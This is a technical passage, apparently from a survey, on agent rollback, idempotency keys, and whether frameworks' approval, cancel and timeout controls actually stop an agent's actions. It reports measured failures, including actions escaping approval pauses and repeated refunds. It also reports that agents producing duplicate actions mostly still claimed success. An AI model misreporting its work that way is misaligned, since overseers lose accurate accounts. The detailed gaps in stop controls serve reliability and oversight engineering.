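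In the refund example, compensating would mean taking $40 back from a customer who was entitled to it, so it is plainly better to go forward and send the email. arc42's *saga pattern*, a guide for software architects, sorts steps into those with a compensating action, a pivot after which the saga must go forward, and later steps that the system can retry until they succeed. Under this scheme, the shop would first mark the refund as pending in its own books, then move the money (the pivot), then send the email. Sending the email before moving the money would risk telling the customer about a refund that never arrives.

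However, going forward conflicts with a stop button. Under Khan's invariant, a run has no further effects once the caller has seen the stop, so the program can't send the email after that. It could send the email before confirming the stop, or it could stop at once and record that the shop owes the customer an email. Stopping at once seems better when a person pressed stop, since they may have noticed something wrong with the email.

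### Compensation when the agent chooses the steps

A classic saga's compensating actions are written in advance, but an agent decides what to do as it goes. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, describes two earlier systems that handle this in different ways. SagaLLM has a language model devise the compensating actions when it plans the work. STRATUS keeps a stack of the actions taken, and a separate agent reverses them.

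*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) uses software, rather than the agent doing the task, to undo completed steps. The software logs every tool call. When a call fails, the software retries it if the error looks temporary, then looks for an alternative, and finally reverses the completed calls, using pairs such as "book flight" and "cancel flight". It then reports the outcome to the agent. Tool makers can declare the pairs; otherwise a model guesses them.

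In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so leaving no trace meant cancelling the first two. An ordinary agent did this in none of three attempts, even with instructions on how to recover. SagaLLM did it once and RAC twice. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system failed all three attempts. Three attempts are too few to rank the systems, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could run it. On a task that couldn't succeed, with no limits set, the repaired version carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations (actions that undo earlier steps).

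RAC has a more serious weakness for the refund example. If it can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Email tools have no compensating action, so RAC would treat some of the least reversible tools as harmless. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a better default, which is to class actions beforehand as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and to require explicit permission for the non-compensable ones.

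There is still little research on rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered.

### Holding effects back until the work is done

Staging means putting outside effects, such as emails, in a queue, often called an outbox, and releasing them only when the rest of the work has succeeded. If the work fails before then, there is no sent email to undo. Staging extends Abrahams's copy-and-swap method beyond the program's memory, with the release taking the place of the swap.

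*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a whole task. The system makes file changes in a shadow copy, puts messages in an outbox, and checks everything together before any of it takes effect. This can reveal a problem that no single call shows, such as an agent that reads a log containing a password, summarises the log and posts the summary to a chat channel. In 45 workflows built to include a violation of this sort, ordinary execution stopped none, stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. When a task had to be abandoned, Cordon discarded the changes in a median of about four milliseconds.

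Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, hold back only the effects that need it. Reversible actions, such as a hotel booking, happen immediately, and the system cancels them if the task fails. An email waits, and the agent receives a message that it is queued. The team ran 500 trials in which a workflow failed and its email should never have gone out:

| Method | Emails that went out wrongly, of 500 |
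|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga with compensation | 400 |
| Replay from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly classified | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix did not reach zero by blocking everything. Two older techniques also reached zero, but they needed more code for each tool. The last row shows how much depends on someone labelling each tool correctly. Atomix controls only the calls that pass through it, so it cannot stop a tool that reaches the network by another route.

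Atomix's advantage was smaller in recovering from faults. On simulated customer-service tasks in which 30% of tool calls failed, Atomix finished 57% of the tasks cleanly and checkpoint replay finished 53%, but with only 30 tasks, that difference could be due to chance. The other methods finished at most 7% cleanly.

Staging can't make the refund and the email a single step. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that a system holding two irreversible effects must still release them one after the other. If the second keeps failing, the system can only retry a limited number of times, stop, and record which effect it released. Only the outside services could make both effects happen together, by agreeing on a shared commit, and ordinary payment and mail services don't offer one. Staging still helps because an interruption can separate the two effects only in the moment between their releases, not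 during the minutes the agent spends thinking between the two calls. This doesn't work if the email has to quote the payment provider's confirmation number, which doesn't exist until the refund goes through.

The strong guarantee is much easier to provide when all the work stays inside a workspace. In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) built a data-analysis agent that keeps only the steps that pass validation and discards the rest from its files and memory. They report a 10.6% improvement in analysis performance over leading agents, including Claude Code. This suggests that an agent can discard failed attempts and still do good work, but the comparison did not test interruptions.

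### Idempotency keys

The refund call may also time out, leaving the agent unsure whether the money moved. The agent can then neither undo the refund nor safely repeat it. An idempotency key makes it safe to repeat the request. The key is a label, such as "refund-order-1182", that the program attaches to the request. The payment provider acts on each label only once and returns the original result if the same label arrives again.

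Checking whether an action went through before retrying it seems simpler than building steps that either finish or leave no trace, but it often fails when the first request is still on its way. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated billing, email and other services, with instructions to do everything exactly once. When an action had succeeded but a timeout hid the reply, the six strongest models repeated it in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. When the first request was still on its way, they caused a duplicate in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and retried before the first request took effect.

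Li proves that no amount of checking can fix this. A request to send an email can time out because it was lost or because it is slow. The Sent folder is empty in both cases, so the agent can't tell them apart. An agent that always completes the task must resend when the request was lost, so it will also resend when the request was only slow, and the customer will get two emails.

Waiting helps only if the delay has a known limit. When every slow request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour did so in 84%.

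Keys worked better and added no delay. When Li changed the simulated services so that every action accepted a key, the models attached one in 98% of runs without being told to, and duplicates fell from 28% of runs to 4%. When agents retried slow requests with the original key, none of the 432 retries created a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or had made up a new key for the retry. Software around the model should therefore choose the key and keep it the same across retries. The request ID in the Model Context Protocol can't serve as this key, because a client has to resend a lost request under a new ID.

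The agents' reports did not reliably reveal their mistakes. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

An idempotency key does nothing unless the service receiving it honours it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small Llama models on 12 business workflows. The models completed 84% of normal runs, but recovered in only 47% of cases where a reply went missing after the action had succeeded. Recovery was 43% with plain retries and 53% with keys, a difference that could be due to chance. Only three of the 12 services recognised keys. On those three, recovery was 100% with no duplicates, while on five others every retry produced a duplicate. Keys for individual calls also failed when a single call made several changes and stopped partway.

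In Li's simulation, the refund is safer than the email because repeating it has no further effect. The mail service originally accepts no key and sends another email each time the request is repeated.

### One way to stop

Compensation, staging and keys all add code that runs only when something goes wrong, and Yuan and colleagues found that such code is often faulty. In 2003 George Candea and Armando Fox proposed crash-only design, in which a program stops only by crashing and starts only by recovering, so its recovery code runs routinely. They reasoned that since a program has to survive crashes anyway, a separate orderly shutdown adds another code path that can have bugs.

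Unlike `Thread.stop`, killing a whole process leaves no damaged memory behind. It would have prevented the ChatGPT exposure by closing the connection that held the unread reply. Starting a new process takes time, and any unsaved work is lost, so the design suits an agent's long task better than a quick database query.

A crash-only version of the refund task would start by saving a short list of steps, each with its own key: refund order 1182, then send the email. Whatever ends the run, the system kills the process, and recovery works through the list with the same keys. Recovery must first check for a record that a person pressed stop and, if it finds one, leave the remaining steps undone. This differs from restoring a checkpoint, and whether agent frameworks' resume features achieve the same result needs to be measured.

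If the payment provider honours the key, the customer gets $40 only once. If the mail service doesn't honour it, a crash just after sending means the shop must risk sending either two emails or none. Two refund notices are better than none, but if the email contains a one-time discount code, the shop might prefer to have a person look into it.

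## Whether pause, cancel and timeout controls stop an agent's actions

A manager who rejects a refund, or a user who presses stop, relies on the agent framework to block the agent's actions. Frameworks offer three main controls: an approval gate (which pauses a run until a person approves or rejects an action), a cancel command, and a timeout. In July 2026, Khan reported tests of these controls in six widely used open-source frameworks. In each framework, at least one control let through an action that its name suggests it would stop.

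### Four conditions for a stop

Khan turns the ordinary meaning of these controls into four conditions:

1. While a run waits for approval, none of its gated effects happens.
2. An effect that the person rejects never happens.
3. Each effect happens at most once, even if the run pauses and resumes.
4. Once the caller has seen a cancellation or a timeout, no further effect of the run lands.

An effect that lands after a reported cancellation is an orphaned effect, and one that lands after a reported timeout is a late effect.

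The four conditions apply at the commit point, so an agent may go on reading, calculating and drafting after a stop. They also only prohibit behavior and don't require any, so a framework that left a run waiting forever for an answer would meet all of them.

### Tests without a model

Khan replaced the model with plain functions because a model might behave differently each time, which would make it hard to tell a fault in the framework from a change in the model's plan. Each probe is the smallest workflow that could show one particular failure, and its tool writes a line to a log at the commit point. He decided what would count as a failure before running each probe. The cancellation probe, for example, cancels a run while a tool is busy, then checks whether the tool writes its log line after the caller has seen the cancellation.

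These probes can establish that a failure exists and how it happens, but they can't show how often it happens in real products.

Khan chose the frameworks because they run work in different ways. LangGraph runs a workflow in rounds, LlamaIndex Workflows passes events from step to step, and Microsoft Agent Framework sends messages to several steps at once. OpenAI's Agents SDK can run several tool calls from a single model turn in parallel. CrewAI assigns tasks to agents with set roles. Including a sixth framework, LangGraph.js, which is a JavaScript version of LangGraph, allows a comparison between two programming languages. Khan could not include closed, hosted agent services because outsiders cannot attach a log to them.

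| Framework and version | Action beside an approval pause | Repeats an effect on resume | Cancelled tool on a worker thread | Cancelled asynchronous tool | Tool still running at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Goes ahead | Yes | Orphaned effect | Stops | Late effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Goes ahead | No | Orphaned effect | No result | No late effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Goes ahead | No | Orphaned effect | Stops | Late effect |
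| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Goes ahead | No | Orphaned effect | Stops | Stops, or refuses the setting |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Has no gate before the action | No result | Orphaned effect | No result | Effect lands, then the timeout appears |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Goes ahead | Yes | Does not apply | Orphaned effect | Late effect |

Each verdict was the same in at least three separate environments, and two adjacent LangGraph releases behaved identically. CrewAI requests human feedback only after a tool has run, so Khan excludes it from the approval count. The repeated effects occur only in the two LangGraph versions, which rerun an interrupted step from the beginning.

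### An action beside a paused one

Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds but not for emails. In the same turn, the model issues calls to refund the $40 and to email the customer that her money is on its way. The framework holds the refund and sends the email. If the manager then rejects the refund, the customer has already read that it's coming.

Khan found that in all five frameworks with an approval gate, the gate pauses only its own branch of the work, and an action on a neighbouring branch still goes ahead.

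Deciding faster doesn't help, because in every failing run the neighbouring action finished inside the step that raised the pause, before the framework returned control to any program that could deliver the manager's answer. Khan varied the length of the pause in LangGraph from zero to two seconds, with 20 runs at each of five lengths, and the action went ahead in all 100 runs. In a separate demonstration, a real web request reached a local server 512 milliseconds before the rejection, but a script had set that delay, so the result shows only the order of events.

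A rejection that comes after the action can't stop it, so the fault that breaks the first condition also breaks the second. Khan therefore treats the two violations as one fault.

A framework could avoid the fault by running tool calls one at a time, which would be slower. The agent that comes with τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for testing models, uses a cruder method, keeping only the first tool call in each turn and dropping the rest. How much the fault matters to a product also depends on its model, since the share of affected runs in Khan's live tests ranged from 0% to 44%.

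### A thousand random workflows

Because a few hand-built probes might have used an unusual arrangement of steps, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them on LangGraph, where the developer decides how the steps connect. Each workflow was a branching tree of three to eight steps. One step, placed at random, was an approval gate, one to three steps had effects, and the rest only read data.

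The results depend on LangGraph's rounds. In each round, the framework starts every step that is ready, and it begins the next round only when the current one is over. The shop's task might run like this:

1. Look up the order.
2. Ask the manager to approve the refund. At the same time, email the customer.
3. Make the refund. At the same time, record in the customer's file that the email went out.

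The approval request pauses the run in the second round, but the email is part of the same round, so it still goes out. Neither action in the third round starts until the manager answers.

| Position of the effect | In the shop's task | Ran during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Same round as the gate, on another branch | Sending the email | 577 of 577 |
| Later round, on another branch | Updating the customer's file | 0 of 331 |
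| Behind the gate | Making the refund | 0 of 363 |

The results are too uniform to be explained by luck or timing. A pause stops LangGraph from starting another round, but the current round still finishes.

The sweep also shows that the fault is narrower than some of Khan's language implies. He describes an operator who requires approval before a refund and expects the refund to wait. In LangGraph, effects placed after the approval gate did wait, all 363 times. Only effects placed beside the gate ran without waiting. A developer who controls the layout can therefore prevent the failure by placing every irreversible action after a gate. This is harder in the OpenAI SDK, where the model decides in each turn which tools to call together.

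Extra approval gates can cause new problems. One of LangGraph's maintainers reported in an issue that when a step has two approval requests pending and a person answers one, the whole step runs again, because the framework doesn't store which answer belongs to which request.

### Orphaned effects and worker threads

Whether a cancelled tool stops depends largely on how its developer wrote it. Python frameworks commonly run many tasks on one thread and switch between them when one has to wait, for instance for a reply from a payment provider. A tool written to work this way, called an asynchronous tool, is easy to cancel because Python can raise the cancellation at the point where the tool is waiting.

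Many tools are ordinary functions that block their thread while they wait, which would freeze every other task on that thread. Frameworks therefore run such a tool in a separate worker thread and have an asynchronous task wait for its result. If the user cancels, the framework ends the waiting task and reports that the run has stopped. But the worker thread doesn't receive the cancellation, so it finishes its work, such as issuing a refund.

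All five Python frameworks produced an orphaned effect this way in Khan's tests. LlamaIndex has its own cancel command, but it also ends only the workflow and leaves the worker thread running. In the three frameworks where Khan also tested an asynchronous tool, the tool stopped and its effect never occurred.

By default, the OpenAI SDK runs synchronous functions on worker threads, which task cancellation can't reach. The synchronous and asynchronous versions of the same refund tool can therefore respond differently to the same stop button, and the person pressing it has no way to know which version is running. The release that Khan tested came after fixes that made the SDK halt its tools once an input check had denied a request. Those fixes made task cancellation more reliable, but they don't help when the work is on a worker thread.

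Whether cancellation works can also depend on the programming language. Khan ran the same asynchronous logic in LangGraph and LangGraph.js. It stopped cleanly in Python, but in JavaScript the framework acknowledged the cancellation and the effect still occurred afterwards. JavaScript represents unfinished work as a promise, which other code can't interrupt. LangGraph.js instead accepts an AbortSignal, an object that signals when the caller wants to stop, and a tool that doesn't respond to it keeps running. A team that moved its agent from Python to JavaScript could therefore lose working cancellation without changing what any tool does.

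A stop also has to cover actions that haven't started. Joshi's catalogue of ways a stop button can fail includes a case in which someone stops a run while an approval request is open. The request stays on the screen, and a later click on Allow runs the action. The fault lies in the framework, which didn't withdraw the request, rather than in a thread. Joshi's tests confirm that his framework now withdraws every open request in the turn, starts no further tools and stops any helper agents. He still lists as open whether the model later receives only true statements about what stopped, and whether the program runs its closing hooks and exits with the right code.

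His list also includes a stop that arrives while the framework is waiting to retry a failed request or switching to a backup model. The framework can handle the stop as another failure and try again.

### What happens at a deadline

A deadline is harder for a framework to honour than a person's stop request, because control is supposed to return to the caller at a set time. If the tool can't be interrupted, the framework must either return on time while the tool is still running or make the caller wait. Khan found four ways of handling this.

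In LangGraph, LangGraph.js and Microsoft Agent Framework, the caller received a timeout on schedule, but the tool's action still took effect later. This wasn't entirely due to the frameworks, because the tested releases of LangGraph for Python and Microsoft's framework had no built-in timeout for a whole run, so Khan used the standard way of setting a deadline in Python.

CrewAI has a time limit, but it waits for the tool to finish before reporting that time ran out. This satisfies a strict reading of the fourth condition, because the effect comes before the report. It is still a poor timeout, because it doesn't free the caller at the deadline and it reports a timeout for work that has finished. A caller that relies on the report and retries may issue a second refund.

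The OpenAI SDK stops an asynchronous tool at its deadline. If a developer sets the SDK's timeout on a synchronous function, the SDK raises an error instead of creating the tool. This seems the best way to handle a tool that the SDK can't interrupt, because the developer learns about the problem before any customer does. The developer then has to rewrite the tool or do without that timeout.

LlamaIndex produced no late effect in Khan's probe, but a user independently reported a handler that ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or timed out. Khan's result therefore probably doesn't extend to every kind of tool.

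### The contrast with Temporal

Engineers may respond to these results by suggesting a durable-execution engine, which is software designed to carry long tasks through crashes. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, the most often recommended engine. Temporal records the result of each completed action in a journal. After a crash, it reruns the workflow's code from the start and supplies the recorded results instead of repeating the actions.

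That solved the problem of repeated effects. Khan had a workflow perform an action and then wait for approval. He shut down the program running the workflow, delivered the approval, and started a new program with nothing in memory, which forced a replay of the workflow's whole history. The effect happened only once. He had switched off Temporal's automatic retries for all the tests so that a retry could not be mistaken for a fault.

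The other three failures remained:

- During an approval wait, an action on a neighbouring branch went ahead while the workflow's own status still read "awaiting decision". Rejecting the request afterwards made no difference.
- A cancelled tool on a worker thread completed its effect after the caller had seen the cancellation.
- A tool that overran its deadline completed its effect after the caller had seen the timeout. Temporal's log even recorded that the timed-out work had finished.

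Developers can fix the second of these themselves. Temporal delivers a cancellation to running work only through heartbeats, short progress messages that a tool sends while it works. When Khan added heartbeats to the same tool, the tool received the cancellation and stopped without causing an effect. A tool that can't send heartbeats, perhaps because it spends all its time in one long call to another company's library, would keep running.

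Khan doesn't count Temporal among the frameworks whose behavior contradicts their documentation. Temporal's documentation describes cancellation as cooperative and doesn't imply that waiting for approval on one branch pauses the others. Moving to Temporal is a good way to stop repeated effects, but developers still need to work on the stop button separately.

### Did the frameworks promise any of this?

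No framework in the study published the four conditions as a specification. Khan acknowledges he inferred them from the controls' names, the documentation and advice written for developers. He calls the failures a mismatch between what operators can reasonably expect and what they get, and leaves it to the maintainers to say which are bugs.

His best evidence for the expectation is LangGraph's documentation, which describes the control as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input". The graph is the whole workflow, and in the standard example tool calls and emails wait until the pause ends. He found no framework whose documentation mentions that neighbouring actions continue. He also cites the maintainer's issue about two pending approvals as a sign that LangGraph's developers want a fuller pause. That evidence is weaker, because the issue is about matching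 answers to requests, not about an action that continues during a pause, and it is open as an enhancement, meaning something the product doesn't yet do.

Other projects, including the Model Context Protocol and A2A, acknowledge how little a cancellation guarantees. *Airlock*, which compares the stop controls of several frameworks and protocols, lists further limits. In A2A, an operator can cancel tasks only one at a time. Microsoft's older Semantic Kernel has an experimental command to cancel a group of agents, but any agent that has already received a message continues. CrewAI 1.15.28 has no stop or cancel command, only limits on time and on the number of rounds.

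There are also sound reasons for the designs. A manager may take an hour to answer, and a parcel lookup doesn't need to wait for that. Khan agrees that parallel branches generally shouldn't block one another. Cooperative cancellation protects shared data from half-finished updates.

These reasons excuse some of the failures better than others. No framework can safely stop a running worker thread without the tool's help, so an orphaned effect is partly a result of using ordinary functions. An approval pause is different, because the framework starts the neighbouring action itself and could first check whether anything in the same step needs approval. Doing so would slow only steps that combine an approval with another action that has an effect. Khan ranks the approval failure as the most serious because it defeats the purpose of the gate when an action is irreversible, while an orphaned or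 late effect usually involves only the action already under way.

Better documentation would help a developer, who can rearrange the steps or choose another type of tool. It does little for the manager, who sees a refund request with two buttons and may never learn that the email has been sent.

### Fixes since July 2026

Microsoft has changed several of these controls since Khan's tests, according to Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's release notes. The most direct fix, released on 7 November in version 1.25.0 for Python, makes the framework end a shell command's whole process group when the command times out.

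A shell command often starts other programs. If the agent runs a script that starts a file upload, the shell, the script and the upload are three separate processes. Ending only the shell can leave the upload running unmonitored. Joshi's framework had a similar problem with a timed-out command. An operating system can group related processes and send a single signal to all of them.

The release note covers only timeouts in stateless shells and does not cover cancellations. Stateless shells start afresh for each command. AI in Testing Daily's *Cross-Layer Cancellation and Orphaned Execution Fencing in Agentic Testing* (2026) presents the new version as part of a method for verifying that cancelled agents have stopped, which is more than the note supports.

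Six days later, version 1.26.0 of Microsoft's framework made cancelling a run interrupt model-written code running in Hyperlight, a sandbox that isolates the code from the rest of the computer. The code also has a default time limit of 30 seconds. Interrupting it requires version 0.9.0 or later of Hyperlight itself. Microsoft's package can still be installed with 0.8.0, which has no other way to interrupt the code, so an operator who updates only the framework may not get this protection.

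The framework also can't interrupt a host callback, which is a request from sandboxed code to the program outside the sandbox, according to Releasebot's copy of the notes. Developers have to set separate time limits for these callbacks. Sandboxed code uses them to run the agent's tools, including any that send email or move money. The new control should therefore work well for ending a runaway calculation, but a refund already in progress could still go through.

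Since October, the .NET version of the framework has automatically rejected approval requests that never receive a response. A fix in Python version 1.22.0 preserves concurrent steps when a workflow pauses, so their work isn't lost, but the release notes for the seven Python versions from 1.20.0 to 1.26.0 list no fix for actions that escape an approval pause. That fault may still be gone, because release notes can leave things out and Khan tested the much earlier 1.10.0. Running his probe on a current version would show whether it remains, and requires neither a model nor a paid account.

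In November, Microsoft removed cancellation and task resumption from the .NET framework's built-in A2A server because reliable resumption wasn't ready. The server can now only complete a run and return a message, and developers who need cancellation or resumption must write their own handler. Customers are better off without a cancel command than with one that reports success while the work continues.

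LangGraph and CrewAI have made partial progress. LangGraph's maintainers merged a fix for single approval requests and closed three bugs in the handling of parallel ones in January 2026, but the wider request was still open when Khan checked in July. CrewAI 1.15.28 has a hook that runs before each tool call, according to *Airlock*, and a developer could use it to build an approval gate. But some errors in the hook let the call proceed, and CrewAI's own human review still comes after the action.

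Defaults are changing quickly, so teams need to test the version they run. AI in Testing Daily suggests giving a tool a three-second delay before it writes to a mock database, cancelling the run after one second, and then watching the database and the computer's list of processes for four seconds. A run passes if nothing appears in the database and no process is left over, regardless of whether the screen shows "cancelled".

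That test covers one moment in a run. Joshi recommends pressing stop at six: before the request goes to the model, while the reply is arriving, while an approval request is open, during a slow hook, during a tool call, and during the wait before a retry. He would repeat the approval and hook cases thirty times each, because their outcome can depend on small differences in timing. If a fault appears in one attempt out of ten, thirty attempts have about a 96% chance of exposing it:

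1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

For a fault that appears once in a hundred attempts, the chance of detecting it is only about 26%. Repetition is therefore a weak test for rare timing faults. A probe that forces the two events into the dangerous order, as Khan's probes do, is a better test.

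## Whether interrupted work can resume without repeating its effects

A run that stops early often has to continue later, after a manager answers a question or a crashed server restarts. In one such case in Khan's tests of stop controls, LangGraph repeated an effect because it reran the interrupted step from the beginning. Other frameworks resume differently, and the method can determine whether a customer is paid once or twice.

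### Three ways to resume

Suppose one step of the shop's task refunds $40 and then asks a manager whether to add a discount code. The run pauses until the manager answers an hour later, and the framework then has to return to the line of code that was waiting.

The simplest way to resume is replay, which runs the step again from its first line. That line makes the refund, so the customer receives a second $40. Replay is harmless if all the code before the question only reads data. A developer can arrange this by putting the question first or by moving the refund to its own step.

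Memoized replay, the method Temporal uses, also reruns the code. When the code reaches the refund, the framework returns the stored confirmation instead of contacting the payment provider.

A framework can also resume from a snapshot, a saved copy of the run's data. The run goes straight to the question if the snapshot was taken after the refund, but it makes the refund again if the latest snapshot was taken before it.

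None of these methods covers a crash after the refund is issued but before it is recorded. In that case, only an idempotency key that the provider recognises prevents a second payment.

### Six properties of a reliable resume

In *Resume Means Resume*, published in August 2026, Khan lists what a developer should be able to rely on when a run continues.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | Recovery continues from the last recorded point, with the data recorded there |
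| Effect exactly-once | No effect happens twice on one branch of a run, whatever the mix of pauses, crashes and resumes |
| Fork determinism | If someone deliberately returns to a saved question and gives a new answer, the new branch follows the new answer |
| Checkpoint validity | The framework rejects data that breaks the declared format instead of saving it |
| Consume-once | Only one resume can use an approval, and a stray repeat of the answer has no effect |
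| Recovery determinism | Two recoveries from identical records make the same choices about what to skip and what to redo |

A framework that refused to resume any run would satisfy all six properties, so Khan adds a requirement that runs can finish, which his four stop conditions lack. He used a proof checker to show that a simple model of a framework can satisfy all six at once, but he doesn't claim that the list is complete.

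### Documented and measured behaviour

Khan tested five frameworks, again using plain functions in place of a model. He logged effects outside the framework so that he could detect a repeat even if the framework's own records were wrong. He simulated a crash with an error in some tests and killed the whole process in others.

| Framework and feature | Documented behaviour | Measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|
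| LangGraph 1.2.9, after a pause | Doesn't repeat completed work | Didn't repeat it |
| LangGraph 1.2.9, after a crash | Doesn't repeat completed work | Repeated it |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2, waiting inside a step | Runs the step again from its start | Ran it again |
| CrewAI 1.15.2, checkpoints | Doesn't repeat completed work | Repeated it |
| CrewAI 1.15.2, saved flow state | No statement either way | Repeated it |
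| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Can resume a saved run | Couldn't resume after a crash inside a step |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Gives the state to the application to store | Repeated nothing on restore |

Khan calls a result a violation only if it contradicts the framework's documentation or silently saves corrupt data. By this standard, repeating a step in LlamaIndex isn't a violation, because LlamaIndex tells developers in its documentation to make earlier work safe to repeat. Splitting the same work into two steps, one that sends the question and one that receives the answer, avoided the repeat.

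LangGraph's clean result after a pause fits Khan's earlier finding, because the framework reruns only the step that paused and leaves finished steps alone.

In Khan's tests, LangGraph repeated finished work after a crash, although its documentation says it stores the results of completed steps so that "you don't re-run the successful nodes". Khan killed the process after LangGraph had saved a task's result, and the task ran again when he resumed in a new process. To check whether this depended on when he killed the process, he killed a two-task run after each of its five saves. Resuming repeated completed work after each of the first four saves, and the fifth save completed the run.

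CrewAI's fault is harder to notice. In the test, one method added 1 to a total and a second added 10, so a correct run ended at 11. Khan made the second method crash and then resumed the run. With saved flow state, the total came to 12, which revealed the repeat. With the newer checkpoint feature, the total was 11, but the outside log showed that the first method had run twice. CrewAI had rebuilt the total from its starting value, which hid the repeat. If the first method charged a card, the customer would pay twice, but the framework's own data would look right.

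The library pydantic-graph could resume a run after a crash between steps. After a crash inside the second step, it couldn't load the file it had saved, so it repeated no effects but couldn't resume either. This matters because an agent spends most of its time inside steps, waiting for a model or a tool. Version 2 of the library removes the ability to resume from a saved file.

In all three frameworks that can save a run while it waits for approval, the approval request survived a crash during the wait, and the approved action happened once.

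LangGraph also broke checkpoint validity. It saved an empty value in a list that the developer had declared as text only, and raised no error at the time. When this happened partway through a workflow, an error appeared one round later, and reading the run's saved history also failed. AutoGen rejected damaged state as soon as the test tried to load it.

Moving a workflow from one framework to another can change how it resumes, and the developer would get no warning. Updating a framework can also change this behaviour, since two resume faults appeared in LangGraph's 1.1 releases and were gone by 1.2.9. DBOS, a durable-execution engine that Khan ran for comparison, passed every test. It took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph's own storage to act on an approval, but the delay would matter little if a manager took several minutes to answer.

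### One approval, sixteen refunds

If the same answer reaches LangGraph again after the run has finished, the framework correctly ignores it. But when Khan had two processes answer one pending approval at the same time, the approved action ran twice in all ten trials. Neither process reported an error, and the saved history showed only one branch.

This fault could occur in a shop that runs its assistant on several servers if a manager double-clicks Approve and each click reaches a different server. Both servers find the approval unused and start the refund, because LangGraph doesn't durably record that the approval has been used until the round containing the refund ends. Storing the data in a database with row locks doesn't help, because LangGraph checks the approval and records its use in two separate operations.

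Khan repeated the test with 2, 3, 4, 8 and 16 processes. He spread their arrivals over 0, 1, 5 or 25 milliseconds and used two databases, SQLite and PostgreSQL. That made 40 combinations, each run ten times. The 400 approvals should have produced 400 actions, but they produced 2,628. If every process had run the action every time, the total would have been 2,640.

He measures the fault by saturation, the average number of actions divided by the number of processes. Saturation was 1.0 in 36 of the 40 combinations and never fell below 0.933. When 16 processes answered at once, one approval led to 16 actions in every trial on both databases, so a shop that approved one $40 refund would pay $640.

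A spread of 25 milliseconds was too short to show when the danger of repeating the action ends, so Khan made the approved step last longer and spread the arrivals of four processes over up to three seconds. In the table, the correct result would be 0.25, because only one of the four processes should run the action.

| Added length of the approved step | All at once | Over 0.1 s | Over 0.5 s | Over 1 s | Over 3 s |
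|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 s | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| 2 s | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

An approval can be reused for about as long as the step it authorizes takes to run. If a refund step waits two seconds for the payment provider, that window is two seconds.

The fault can occur even on a small computer, and whether or not the two processes share a machine. On a small cloud machine with a single processor, 320 approvals produced 1,342 actions. Khan also ran the two processes on separate machines, one beside the database and the other so far away that each query took about 450 milliseconds. When the approved step lasted five seconds, the action ran twice in all ten trials. In an earlier attempt with a two-second step, the distant process was always too late, and the action ran once.

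These tests show what LangGraph does when answers overlap, but not how often this happens in practice. The remedy is to record the approval's use in the shared database before the action starts, in a single operation that can succeed for only one process. Khan's add-on REMIT does this.

### Counting uses of an approval

If the server records the approval as used before making the refund, a crash between the two steps leaves the approval used up and the customer without the refund. The system needs a way to finish an approved action without treating a retry as a new action.

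Single-use tokens don't always stop an agent from repeating an action after an interruption. Suppose a user approves a $500 transfer, and the system gives the agent a single-use token. The transfer succeeds but the reply gets lost, so the agent asks again. The system issues a new token for the same approval, and the second transfer passes every check. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) recorded 10,152 agent runs with uncertain outcomes, such as a lost reply, and found that agents frequently requested the same action again.

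Their remedy, CapLease, keeps a permanent count for each approval, however many tokens the system issues. Each permitted use passes through three states:

1. Issued, when the user has approved the action.
2. Prepared, just before the call goes out with a fixed idempotency key.
3. Committed, when the receiving service confirms the action.

After a crash, a use marked as prepared may or may not have taken effect, so CapLease sends the call again with the same key. If the service ignores keys, CapLease can still limit how many uses it admits, but it can't guarantee that the transfer happens only once.

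An ordinary server-side ledger with the same records gave equal protection in the tests, so the permanent count matters more than the design of the token. Both versions need software that recognises when two differently written requests are the same action. CapLease refuses a request if it can't determine whether the action is the same, which will sometimes block legitimate work.

### A retry or a second branch

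Limiting each approval to a single use can conflict with forking, a feature that developers want and several frameworks support. Forking lets a person return to a saved point and continue from there on a new branch. This is useful for testing what an agent would have done with a different answer, or for running the same answer again.

Suppose a server receives the message "approve, question 7", acts on it, and later receives an identical message. The network may have delivered the first message twice, in which case consume-once requires the server to do nothing. Or a tester may have deliberately gone back to rerun the approved branch, in which case the server should start a new branch with its own refund.

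*Resume Means Resume* proves that no server can correctly handle both a message repeated by the network and a deliberate request for a new branch. The message and the server's records are the same in both cases, so the server must respond in the same way. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the server's chances of being right in the two cases add up to at most 1, and it will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Li's proof about lost and slow emails uses similar reasoning. The solution is to add to the message either an ID that stays the same when the network repeats it or a flag that requests a new branch.

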